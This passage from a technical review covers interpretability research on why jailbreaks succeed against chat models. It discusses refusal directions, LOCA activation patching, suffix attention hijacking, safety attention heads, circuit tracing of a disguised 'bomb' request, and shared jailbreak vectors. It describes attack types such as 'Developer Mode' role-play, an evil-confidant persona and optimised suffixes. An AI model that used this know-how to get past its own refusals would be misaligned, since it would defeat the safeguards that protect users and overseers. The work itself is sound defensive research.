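3. Changing the activations along its direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. The way the behaviour changes shows what information the direction carries.

Most of the detectors described so far have evidence only from the first two levels. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction has evidence from the third, because steering along it changes both the model's refusals and its judgements of harm.

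### Removing the political signal

For the third level, Frank suppressed the political direction in four models. In Qwen3-8B this stopped the refusals, but the model then made things up, such as replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Of 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date. Suppressing a safety-refusal direction in the same model caused no wrong-event answers. Frank concludes that the political direction in this model also carries facts about the topic, which is evidence at the fourth level.

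There is another possible explanation. Frank's formula is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this erases the direction, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiment. Frank used values from 2 to 20 for this model. At $\alpha = 8$, a component of 1 along the direction becomes −7, so the intervention reverses the signal and makes it much stronger. Most refusals persisted at $\alpha = 2$ but had stopped by $\alpha = 8$. Some of the false answers may therefore come from activations far outside their normal range. The clean result for the safety direction counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

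Frank reports that suppressing the direction in the other three models removed censorship and left mostly accurate answers. Refusals did disappear, but the experiment is weak evidence about these models. They had refused only two, three and five of 48 prompts before the suppression, and the number of accurate answers across the three rose from 15 to 17 out of 32. For the DeepSeek model, the largest change from an unrelated control direction was as big as its whole refusal rate.

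Yi-1.5-9B is a simpler example of detection without action. Probes could recognise political questions in its activations, but the model refused none of them in English. Frank takes this to mean that Yi's training never linked the topic to refusal. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems, and did not intervene on it. Still, the probe's accuracy alone would not distinguish Yi from a model that censors heavily.

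### Does the angle between directions matter?

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether the angle between a model's detection and control directions measures the gap between detecting a behavior and controlling it. They studied hallucination, not jailbreaks, by asking Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and recording whether it declined to answer or made something up.

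From the fifth layer onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones (AUC 1.000). Yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

The researchers then compared a direction that detects invented things with one that controls refusal. The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so adding 10 units of the first direction moves the activations only 1.2 units along the second. This overlap is small, but larger than the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions in this model would typically have.

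The researchers picked both directions by hand from the model's output weights, which turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token, rather than taking them from the perfect probe. For detection, they took the weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted those for confident ones such as "Paris". For control, they took the weights for openings such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted those for ones such as "Yes". Some words are used in both directions. "I" and "The" are each either added in both or subtracted in both, while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. The value of 0.12 may therefore depend partly on which words the researchers chose.

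They also computed a detecting direction from average activations, without choosing any words. Its cosine with the controlling direction was −0.06. It separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. The hand-picked detecting direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, even though it was also almost at right angles to the controlling direction.

For another behaviour, one direction could be used for both detection and control. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Gemma always put the answer inside a code block. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code-block marker from those for an opening brace. This direction distinguished the two formats, and adding it removed the code block every time. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

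Galeone and colleagues tested whether a high cosine makes a behaviour easy to control and concluded that it doesn't. The format direction had a cosine of 1 only because they used one vector for both purposes. When they computed a separate format direction from average activations, it was almost at right angles to the one that controlled the format. Measured this way, the cosine was close to chance for both behaviours, although only the format was easy to control. The cosine didn't predict what a model would do by default either. A small Llama model had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented thing.

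The controlling direction detected format almost perfectly, with an AUC close to 1, but its AUC was only about 0.7 for invented things. This comparison covers just two behaviours, so it would need testing on more before being treated as a rule.

The researchers narrowed the gap by turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the controlling one. On new questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. For more plausible inventions, such as a treaty that never existed, they rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But the researchers did not try the unrotated directions on these questions. In an earlier test with 20 invented items, the model refused 80% to 90% of the time at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so the rotation may not have caused the improvement.

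Estimates of the angle can also be unreliable. Frank got a cosine of 0.83 between the political and safety directions in Yi with 8 pairs of safety prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. The prompts on which the two signals disagree, and the different effects of steering, are therefore better evidence than a low cosine for Zhao and colleagues' claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

### Equal accuracy with unequal effects

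Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the causal effects of several directions for the same behaviour. The study concerns questions that a model can't answer correctly. The model may decline or confabulate, meaning it confidently gives a wrong answer. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals usually begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

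Kazei trained a probe on the activations just before the reply to predict whether the model would refuse or confabulate. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question, so it picked up information that the wording alone didn't reveal.

Kazei then added the probe's direction to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about as long as the activations, 97% of the replies opened with a refusal phrase, up from 10%. But only 30% were refusals. The rest began like a refusal and then answered the question. Making the model start with the refusal phrase, without changing its activations, led to about the same share of refusals. The direction therefore seems to control the opening words, and the rest of the reply follows from those.

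Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers. It left 93% of correct answers correct, so the direction doesn't seem to affect the model's knowledge.

The most direct evidence on how reading a signal relates to controlling the model comes from a second probe. Kazei trained the first probe on activations after the model's final rescaling step, but steered the activations before that step. A probe trained before the step, where the steering was applied, might have found a better direction. The second probe was just as accurate, but its direction had only half the causal effect, so accuracy could not have shown which direction would control the model better. Kazei suggests that the first direction is more powerful because the rescaled activations are only one linear step away from the next-token scores.

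Kazei found two more directions that could produce refusal openings. One was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The other came from optimising a vector directly to make refusal openings more likely. The angles between these two and the probe's direction ranged from 50 to 81 degrees, yet all three made most of the wrong answers open like refusals. The autoencoder feature needed a push about half as large as the probe's direction did. So a detector's direction may still control the model's behaviour even if it is at a wide angle to another direction known to do so.

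The models and groups of prompts were small, and Qwen judged its own answers. Kazei repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with steering along random directions of the same length. At the larger of two moderate steering strengths, the refusal direction turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with at most 20% for the random directions. Kazei didn't test whether refusing for lack of knowledge uses the same direction as refusing a harmful request.

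Jailbreak experiments also need to distinguish a reply's opening from the whole answer. If researchers steered a model along a detector's direction during a successful jailbreak and checked only for stock refusal phrases, they might count a reply as a refusal even if it apologized and then gave the harmful instructions.

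## How is the cause of one successful jailbreak traced?

Researchers trace a successful jailbreak using activation patching. They copy activations from the run in which the model refused the plain request into the run in which it answered the jailbreak, and look for the smallest set of replacements that brings back the refusal.

The jailbreak must have clearly worked, because if the original answer was vague, it is hard to tell whether a patch has removed the behaviour. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of successful jailbreaks for testing patches of this kind, includes only answers that give clear, usable help with something harmful.

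### Necessary and sufficient changes

Researchers can copy activations in either direction between the jailbreak run and the run where the model refused the plain request. If copying activations from the refused run into the jailbreak brings back the refusal, the change they undid was necessary for the attack. If copying them from the jailbreak into the refused run makes the model answer the plain request, that change was sufficient on its own.

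In the toy model, the loss of *b* passes both tests, but the tests can give different results when a refusal has several sources. Suppose the refusal signal is the sum of two parts, each equal to 1 in the plain request and 0 in the jailbreak. The test results then depend on how strong the signal must be for the model to refuse.

| The model refuses when the sum is above | Restoring one part in the jailbreak | Removing one part from the refused run | Losing one part is |
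|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum is 1, still answers | Sum is 1, answers | sufficient, not necessary |
| 0.5 | Sum is 1, refuses | Sum is 1, still refuses | necessary, not sufficient |

In the second row, restoring either part brings back the refusal, so there are two equally small explanations. A method that stops after finding one will miss the other change the jailbreak made.

A patch can also stop a harmful answer just by disrupting the model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) checks for this in a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to break the rules in its system prompt. The researchers averaged the last-token activations from runs where the model resisted and inserted this average into runs where it complied. Inserting activations from benign prompts, activations from other complying runs, or random noise of the same size had much smaller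 effects, so the result depended on what they inserted.

Pairing individual prompts is harder because they differ in length. A plain request may have 15 tokens and a role-play jailbreak 600. The chat template's tokens are the same in both, so researchers can pair those one to one, but nothing in the plain request corresponds to the jailbreak's 400th token.

### How LOCA chooses its patches

Kumar and Ahuja developed a method called LOCA, for "local, causal" explanations, that handles prompts of different lengths. If the plain request is shorter than the jailbreak, LOCA repeats the request's activations to match the jailbreak's length. For a 15-token request and a 600-token jailbreak, each request token's activations would appear about 40 times in a row. If the plain request is longer, LOCA skips some of its tokens. It excludes the tokens before the user's text, because their activations are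 identical in both runs.

LOCA doesn't replace a token's whole activation vector. It uses a sparse autoencoder, whose features each have a direction in activation space, and copies only the part of the vector along one feature. If $h_j$ is the jailbreak's vector at a token, $h_o$ is the matched vector from the refused run, and $v$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, the patched vector is

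$$\tilde h_j = h_j - (h_j \cdot v)\,v + (h_o \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if $h_j$ is (3, 4), $h_o$ is (1, 6) and $v$ is (0, 1), the patched vector is (3, 6). The patch sets the second number to its value in the refused run, whereas Arditi and colleagues' erasure would set it to zero. The patched vector is therefore more likely to stay within the model's normal range.

To judge a patch, LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

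$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o \parallel p_j) = \sum_t p_o(t)\,\log\frac{p_o(t)}{p_j(t)}$$

Here $p_o(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ after the plain request and $p_j(t)$ is its probability after the jailbreak. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the model starts its reply with "I", as in "I cannot help", 90% of the time after the plain request but only 5% of the time after the jailbreak. If we treat all other openings as one token, the divergence is 2.38. A patch that raises the 5% to 60% reduces the divergence to 0.23.

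Testing every possible patch would take far too long, since a long jailbreak can have tens of millions of combinations of token and feature. LOCA therefore estimates the effect of each patch with a score:

$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \parallel p_j) \cdot v\big] \times \big[(h_{o,M(i)} - h_{j,i}) \cdot v\big]$$

The first bracket is the gradient, or how fast the divergence changes as the feature gets stronger at token $i$. The second is the gap between the two runs on that feature, where $M(i)$ is the matched token in the plain request. Their product approximates how much the divergence would change if the gap were closed. LOCA picks the patch with the most negative score. Here is an invented example with four candidates and a starting divergence of 4.0.

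| Token and feature | Gradient | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "assistant", harmful request | −2.0 | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| closing bracket, request for code | +1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| "the", weapons | −4.0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| "story", fiction | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The weapons feature has the largest effect per unit, but the two runs hardly differ on it, so patching it would change little. Patching the fiction feature would move the jailbreak run further from the refused one. LOCA selects the harmful-request feature, which should lower the divergence from 4.0 to about 1.0.

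LOCA then applies this patch, runs the rest of the model again and recalculates every score, and the scores can change a lot. If the restored harmful-request feature already makes the model ignore the request for code, the gradient for the code feature might fall from 1.5 to 0.2, which would make its score only −0.2. A method that kept the first ranking would still patch this feature second, with little effect.

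The scores are estimates, because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes and a patch may be large. Kumar and Ahuja compared the predicted and actual changes for 28,000 patches in a Llama model and found a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest in the earliest layer they tested, where the patched activations still pass through many later layers.

Choosing the best patch at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because a later patch could make an earlier one unnecessary. Researchers could check for this by removing the patches one at a time after the model refuses, but Kumar and Ahuja don't report doing so.

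### How often LOCA restores the refusal

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four chat models, patching one layer at a time, with up to 20 patches. They counted a response as a refusal if its most likely first token was the same as for the plain request. If the model never refused, they recorded 20 patches.

| Model | Suitable pairs | Average patches needed | Where LOCA generally succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
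| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 6 to 8 | early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 (140 tested) | 9 | from layer 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | 10 | layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 12 | by layer 10 |

The refusal rate reached 100% at layer 7 in Llama and at layer 38 in Gemma 3. Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods that also look for sparse-autoencoder features behind refusal. The earlier methods often failed to produce a refusal even after 20 patches.

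The comparison favours LOCA in one respect, because all the main measures concern the first token, which LOCA optimises. The two earlier methods have other targets, such as finding features that strengthen a refusal direction, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both to patch single tokens. In a smaller but fairer test on 50 Llama jailbreaks, they applied all 20 patches, let the model write its whole answer and used a separate grader to decide whether the jailbreak had still succeeded. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than either earlier method at every layer.

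To see which parts of the method matter, Kumar and Ahuja tested two simpler versions on Gemma 2. Both ranked the patches only once, but one averaged the gradient over all tokens while the other used a separate gradient for each token. The full method did better than both on every measure. The earlier methods also average over tokens and choose all their patches at once, which helps explain why they did worse.

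When Kumar and Ahuja paired the instruction tokens at random, LOCA worked about as well on Llama as it did with the original matching scheme. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information, so any of them can supply a useful value.

A patch at a particular word in a LOCA explanation therefore shows only that giving the feature a value from the refused run at that point helps restore the refusal. It doesn't show that the jailbreak changed how the model processed a corresponding word in the plain request, because there may be no such word. Taking the value from a different refused request would test whether it has to come from the same request.

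The tokens LOCA selected also varied with depth. In Llama's early layers, they were mostly words and punctuation in the user's instruction. By the middle layers, they were mostly template tokens and the instruction's punctuation. The researchers count every template token as punctuation, which exaggerates the shift towards punctuation, but the template's growing role fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is most visible at the template tokens.

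### The "Developer Mode" jailbreak

As a case study, Kumar and Ahuja used a jailbreak in which Llama was told to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire illegal firearms. They ran LOCA on it once at layer 11 and once at layer 3. The table lists the patches in order, with the text that usually activates each feature.

| Layer | Token | What usually activates the feature | Change | Divergence afterwards |
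|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant" in the template | the same token after a harmful request | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | closing bracket and full stop | text after a request for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | generic text with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" in the template | newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | closing bracket and full stop | full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
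| 3 | full stop | full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | marker that ends the user's turn | the same marker after harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

At layer 11, patching two features was enough to bring back the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a refusal-related feature for harmful requests and made acting in "Developer Mode" resemble answering a harmless question about code. The experiment directly shows that changing these two features together made the reply start like a refusal. The rest of their conclusion depends on whether the features are described correctly.

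Those descriptions are based on examples of text that activate each feature, and the examples can be misleading. In *Circuits Updates*, preliminary research notes from Anthropic, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe a feature that seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When they tried more varied text, the feature activated just as strongly on code that defined something called "Bomb" and on a request for a meme about the bomb emoji. Similarly, the "harmless code" feature in the Llama model may respond to something else that code requests and the jailbreak have in common.

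The trace at layer 3 is much harder to interpret. Its first patch is at the word "fabricating", in a passage instructing the model to make up answers it doesn't know. The patch weakens a feature with no clear meaning. Kumar and Ahuja take this as evidence that the model treated it as harmless to invent website addresses for buying firearms, but the feature responds to generic text, so it is weak evidence for such a specific claim.

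The researchers can't explain the last patch. It strengthens a feature that normally responds to harmless questions, yet after this patch the model refuses. They think they have probably misread the feature, and say that interpreting early layers was slow and error-prone. LOCA can therefore find a small set of changes that gets the model to refuse without explaining why the jailbreak worked.

### When the first token misleads

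The first token of a reply also doesn't always show whether the model refuses. Kumar and Ahuja found that the refusal and the jailbroken answer started with the same word in 102 of 1,018 Llama pairs and 82 of 1,504 Gemma 2 pairs. In one example, the model began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then gave a second answer that complied. In another, the jailbreak asked for numbered pieces of writing, so the answer began with the Roman numeral "I".

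In both examples, the divergence is already low before LOCA makes its first patch, so LOCA has almost nothing to optimise, and the first-token measure counts the harmful answer as a refusal. The overlap occurs mainly in a few types of jailbreak, so researchers can largely predict where it will be a problem. Kumar and Ahuja suggest comparing the first several tokens instead.

A longer comparison would also help with replies like those in Kazei's study, where steering often produced an opening refusal followed by an answer. The 50-request test covers whole answers, but only after all 20 patches, so it doesn't show whether a full refusal had returned after the first six or so, when the opening changed.

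### From a suffix to the template tokens

The patches in LOCA change the activations at a given point but don't show how the jailbreak's influence got there. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, from June 2025, traces this route for optimised suffixes, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Because only attention moves information between token positions, the researchers could block a route by preventing one group of tokens from attending to another.

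Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks that used an adversarial suffix and blocked the suffix's influence on one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Almost every attack failed when they blocked its influence on the chat-template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked its influence on other groups.

The suffix's effect on the template tokens is necessary for most of these attacks. It does more than make the model open its reply with a word like "Sure", from which the rest of the harmful answer might follow. When the researchers supplied that opening themselves and blocked the route to the template, the attacks still failed. Even with a longer opening that agreed to the request, blocking the route stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

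To test sufficiency, attention outputs at the template tokens were copied from the successful attack to the failed one in each of the 300 matched pairs. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, and copying a few tokens of the reply as well increased the effect slightly. However, these outputs contain information from the whole prompt, so copying them doesn't isolate the suffix's contribution. The blocking experiment does isolate it, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

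The researchers also measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from each part of the prompt. If $Y$ is the total output and $Y_S$ is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's share is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the total is (3, 4), with (3, 3) from the suffix and (0, 1) from the request. The suffix's share is 21/25, or 84%, and the request's is 16%. In tests with 30 harmful requests, the optimised suffixes contributed at least 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten instructions to agree. The request contributed very little in the later layers.

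Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have larger shares, even among prompts that the model refused, so a large share doesn't guarantee success. The share measures only how much the suffix adds. The study doesn't establish which directions the suffix strengthens, how these relate to the harmfulness and refusal directions, or what the MLP layers contribute.

The researchers used the result to build a defence. It takes the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and reduces each to a tenth of its strength, so it works without locating the start of a suffix. On a set of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma, 16% for a Qwen model and 24% for a Llama model. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

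### Attention heads that favour refusing or continuing

Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information separately. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (March 2026), Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for the heads involved in a jailbreak that invites the model to continue a text. They used two prompts that contain the same words but put the invitation in different places, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain why the model refuses one and answers the other far more often.

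The researchers copied one head's activations at a time between the two runs and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. Let $P_{\text{cl}}$ be the probabilities in the refused run, $P_*$ those in the jailbreak run and $P_{\text{pt}}$ those after patching. A head's score is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P_*) - \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P_{\text{pt}})$$

Deng and colleagues describe copying heads from the jailbreak run into the refused run, and say that a high score means the patch moves the model back towards refusing. Either the copying direction they describe or their ranking must be wrong, because a head with no effect would get the highest score. If the two runs differ by 4 and copying a head changes nothing, its score is 4 − 0 = 4. Their reading of a high score would be right if they had copied heads from the refused run into the jailbreak.

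Their later experiments test the chosen heads directly, so they don't depend on the formula. The researchers turned off each of the ten top-ranked heads and measured how often the jailbreak succeeded. They called a head a "safety head" if turning it off made the jailbreak succeed more often, and a "continuation head" if the jailbreak then succeeded less often. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama 2 when the researchers turned off three heads at once.

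| Test set | No change | Three safety heads off | Three continuation heads off | Three random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 34.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

Turning off random heads made almost no difference, so the chosen heads do affect the outcome. But with the three continuation heads off, the success rate was still at least 70% of what it had been, so these heads account for only part of the jailbreak's success. The replies were also limited to 32 tokens, so the judge model scored only the start of each answer.

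Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak results from a conflict between safety training and the model's basic tendency to continue a text. The names of the heads make this sound better established than it is. Any head that affects the success rate is by definition either a safety head or a continuation head, so finding both kinds is no surprise. To show that the continuation heads serve a general tendency to continue text, the researchers would also need to test them on ordinary text.

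They did test what the safety heads do, using a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task in which "Yes" means that a request is harmful. Turning off the safety heads in Llama 2 reduced the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 52%, and making them five times as strong raised it to 96%. In Qwen2.5, turning them off changed nothing, but making them five times as strong reduced the share from 97% to 45%, apparently because the heads push the model towards "No" even when "No" means "harmless". The safety heads seem to help recognise harm in Llama 2 but to produce refusals in Qwen2.5.

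The researchers also used both kinds of head to steer the models. At each step, they ran the model once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads, and added the difference in the next-token scores to the normal scores. On Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. When they used random heads instead, it fell only to 24% and 53%. This is further evidence that the heads matter, but the study doesn't explain how moving the invitation changes the balance between them.

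### A disguised word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) started from a single reply and worked backwards to find the features that had produced each word, whereas the other traces start by comparing prompts or by comparing blocked and open routes. The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the puzzle and began to answer, but refused in its second sentence, so the attack only partly succeeded.

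*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the team's method in detail. The researchers build a replacement model in which interpretable features, 30 million in this case, approximate the MLP layers. It copies the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed. Anything the features fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the next word, and test it by changing features in the original model.

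In the graph for the plain request, features for "bomb" and "make" activated features for making a bomb. These activated features for harmful requests, which led to the first word of a refusal. This chain was missing when the model began its reply to the jailbreak. Separate features contributed each letter of the answer, but the graph contained no feature for the whole word until the model had written it.

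It is harder to explain why the model didn't refuse as soon as the word "bomb" appeared. At that point, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength in the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something.

The researchers tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature on the newly written word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening more general features for the word "bomb" never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. The missing connection is therefore a good candidate for the cause, although the feature had to be activated unusually strongly for the test to succeed.

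The graph could not show why the connection was missing, because it includes only the features that were active and their effects. It also doesn't show how the model chooses which tokens to attend to, because the attention patterns are fixed. This became a problem when the researchers studied the late refusal. When they turned off features that mark the start of a new sentence, the model still refused with attention fixed, but continued to comply when attention could change too. An important part of the mechanism was therefore in the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

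Later Anthropic work on the Transformer Circuits Thread examines attention heads directly. In a multiple-choice example, heads that normally attend to the correct answer often attended to a wrong one when the model was under what the researchers call "harm pressure". This isn't a jailbreak, but similar analysis could help explain why the features for "bomb" and "make" failed to combine.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. Chen and Lindsey applied the method to a simpler disguise of the same request, which Haiku refused. They had expected this prompt to fall between the plain request and the partly successful jailbreak, but they found no features specifically about making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence on the refusal.

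If that was right, replacing "make" with "detect" should not change the outcome. Chen and Lindsey tried it and, as the trace had predicted, Haiku refused the harmless question too, although it answered the same question without the disguise. But when they followed the refusal further back, they reached mostly error nodes. They suspect that Haiku had learned during training to refuse text disguised in this way, but they found no feature that would confirm it.

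## Do different jailbreaks succeed for the same reason?

LOCA explains one jailbreak at a time. Kumar and Ahuja contrast this with earlier work that explained all jailbreaks with the same few concepts, such as harmfulness and refusal. If one explanation covered every attack, a single repair might stop even attacks nobody has seen yet. Otherwise, each new type of attack may need its own diagnosis.

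Two groups of researchers have tested whether different jailbreaks succeed for the same reason, and their conclusions seem opposite. Both took many of their attacks from *Jailbroken*, so the choice of attacks probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

### A vector that stops other jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) computed a "jailbreak vector" for each type of attack. They ran the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, took the difference in middle-layer activations at the end of the instruction, and averaged it over 282 requests. They then subtracted each vector at every token while the model responded to jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including those of other types.

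The study covers 26 attack types and seven models, but the researchers computed vectors only for attacks that worked often enough on a given model. That left 12 to 14 types for each of the four models easier to jailbreak, and two or three for each Llama model.

In the four easier models, the vectors pointed in similar directions, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, and the other represented happiness.

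Ball and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks had something in common because they all made the request seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they computed a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. They then removed the part of each jailbreak vector along the harmfulness vector and repeated the steering. The table gives the percentage of previously successful attacks that still succeeded.

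| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| MPT 7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3 | 2.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2 | 14.1 | 35.4 |

Subtracting a jailbreak vector stopped nearly all the attacks, including types other than the vector's own. Even the vector for optimised suffixes, which look like gibberish, stopped every jailbreak tested on the Vicuna and Qwen models. Qwen's result may be partly due to damage to the model, because subtracting the vectors lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 16 percentage points. The other models lost at most 5 points.

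Without the harmfulness part, the vectors stopped fewer attacks but still did better than a random vector. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of it but not all of it. Removing harmfulness made little difference in MPT, so the vectors for that model must share something else. The last column gives the same mean and standard deviation for the two smaller Llama models, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

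This removal test was new in the published version. Ball and colleagues' 2024 preprint covered four models and described its perspective as correlational.

How much an attack lowered the harmfulness reading didn't predict how often it worked. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks lowered the reading more than most attacks did but worked on only 30% of requests to Qwen. Asking the model to play an evil confidant lowered the reading less and worked on 96%.

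### Is the shared part harmfulness or refusal?

The harmfulness vector may partly measure refusal, because it comes from activations at the marker that ends the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is most visible in the template. Ball and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated their harmfulness readings with activations averaged over all tokens. The readings still fell, but less than before in every model except MPT.

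The comparison with random vectors shows that the jailbreak vectors do more than disrupt the model, but any vector that strengthens refusal might stop these attacks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering towards various behaviours can make jailbreaks succeed more or less often, which they attribute to the steering vectors' overlap with refusal directions.

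A refusal vector computed only from plain requests would be a better control. If it stopped as many attacks as the jailbreak vectors, we would know that a stronger refusal signal can override all these jailbreaks, but not how each one weakens refusal.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, rather than whether a request was harmful. Their dataset, which LOCA also uses, contains 10,800 prompts, made up of 300 harmful requests and the 10,500 jailbreaks produced by applying 35 attack methods to each request.

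The researchers ran the prompts through five models and used an automated grader to label the answers. For each model, they selected equal numbers of successful and failed prompts, then trained probes on the activations at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network and a small transformer, both non-linear.

The researchers first tested the probes on new prompts made with the same methods as the training prompts. Then, for each of the ten most successful methods, they trained a probe without that method's prompts and tested it on them. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly.

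| Model | Linear, familiar methods | Linear, new method | Neural network, familiar methods | Neural network, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77 | 47 | 75 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 62 | 86 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 64 | 81 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 79 | 87 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 | 41 | 81 | 51 |

On familiar jailbreak methods, all three probe designs were more than 80% accurate for the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma and Qwen. On new methods, average accuracy was below 70% for every model except Ministral, and many individual results were worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but they acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

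There are at least two other possible reasons for the drop. One is that the probes learned to recognise attack methods. On Ministral, a persona called AIM worked more than 90% of the time, while several encodings almost never worked. If half the training prompts used a method that works 90% of the time and the rest used one that works 10% of the time, a probe could predict success with 90% accuracy just by telling the two methods apart. That probe would contain no information about why attacks succeed, and it would have no basis for predicting whether a new method works.

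The other possible reason is the threshold. The researchers balanced successes and failures across the training data, but they tested each new method on 300 prompts, where the balance could be very different. If 30 of the 300 prompts succeed and the probe predicts success for all 300, its accuracy is 10%, even if it gives every successful prompt a higher score than every failed one. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring ranking, and their classifier ranked attacks well on a new type of wrapper.

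### Using the probes to change behaviour

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to make models refuse. With the linear probe, they subtracted a fixed multiple of its weight vector from the activations. With the non-linear probes, they repeatedly adjusted the activations $h$ to bring the probe's score closer to a target that means "this attack will fail":

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

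Here $L$ is the squared difference between the score and the target, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. A linear probe pushes every prompt in the same direction, while a non-linear probe can push a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt in different directions.

The researchers tested this on 100 plain harmful requests, using settings that barely changed the MMLU score. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on the probes' training data. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully.

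| Model | No change | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 21 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
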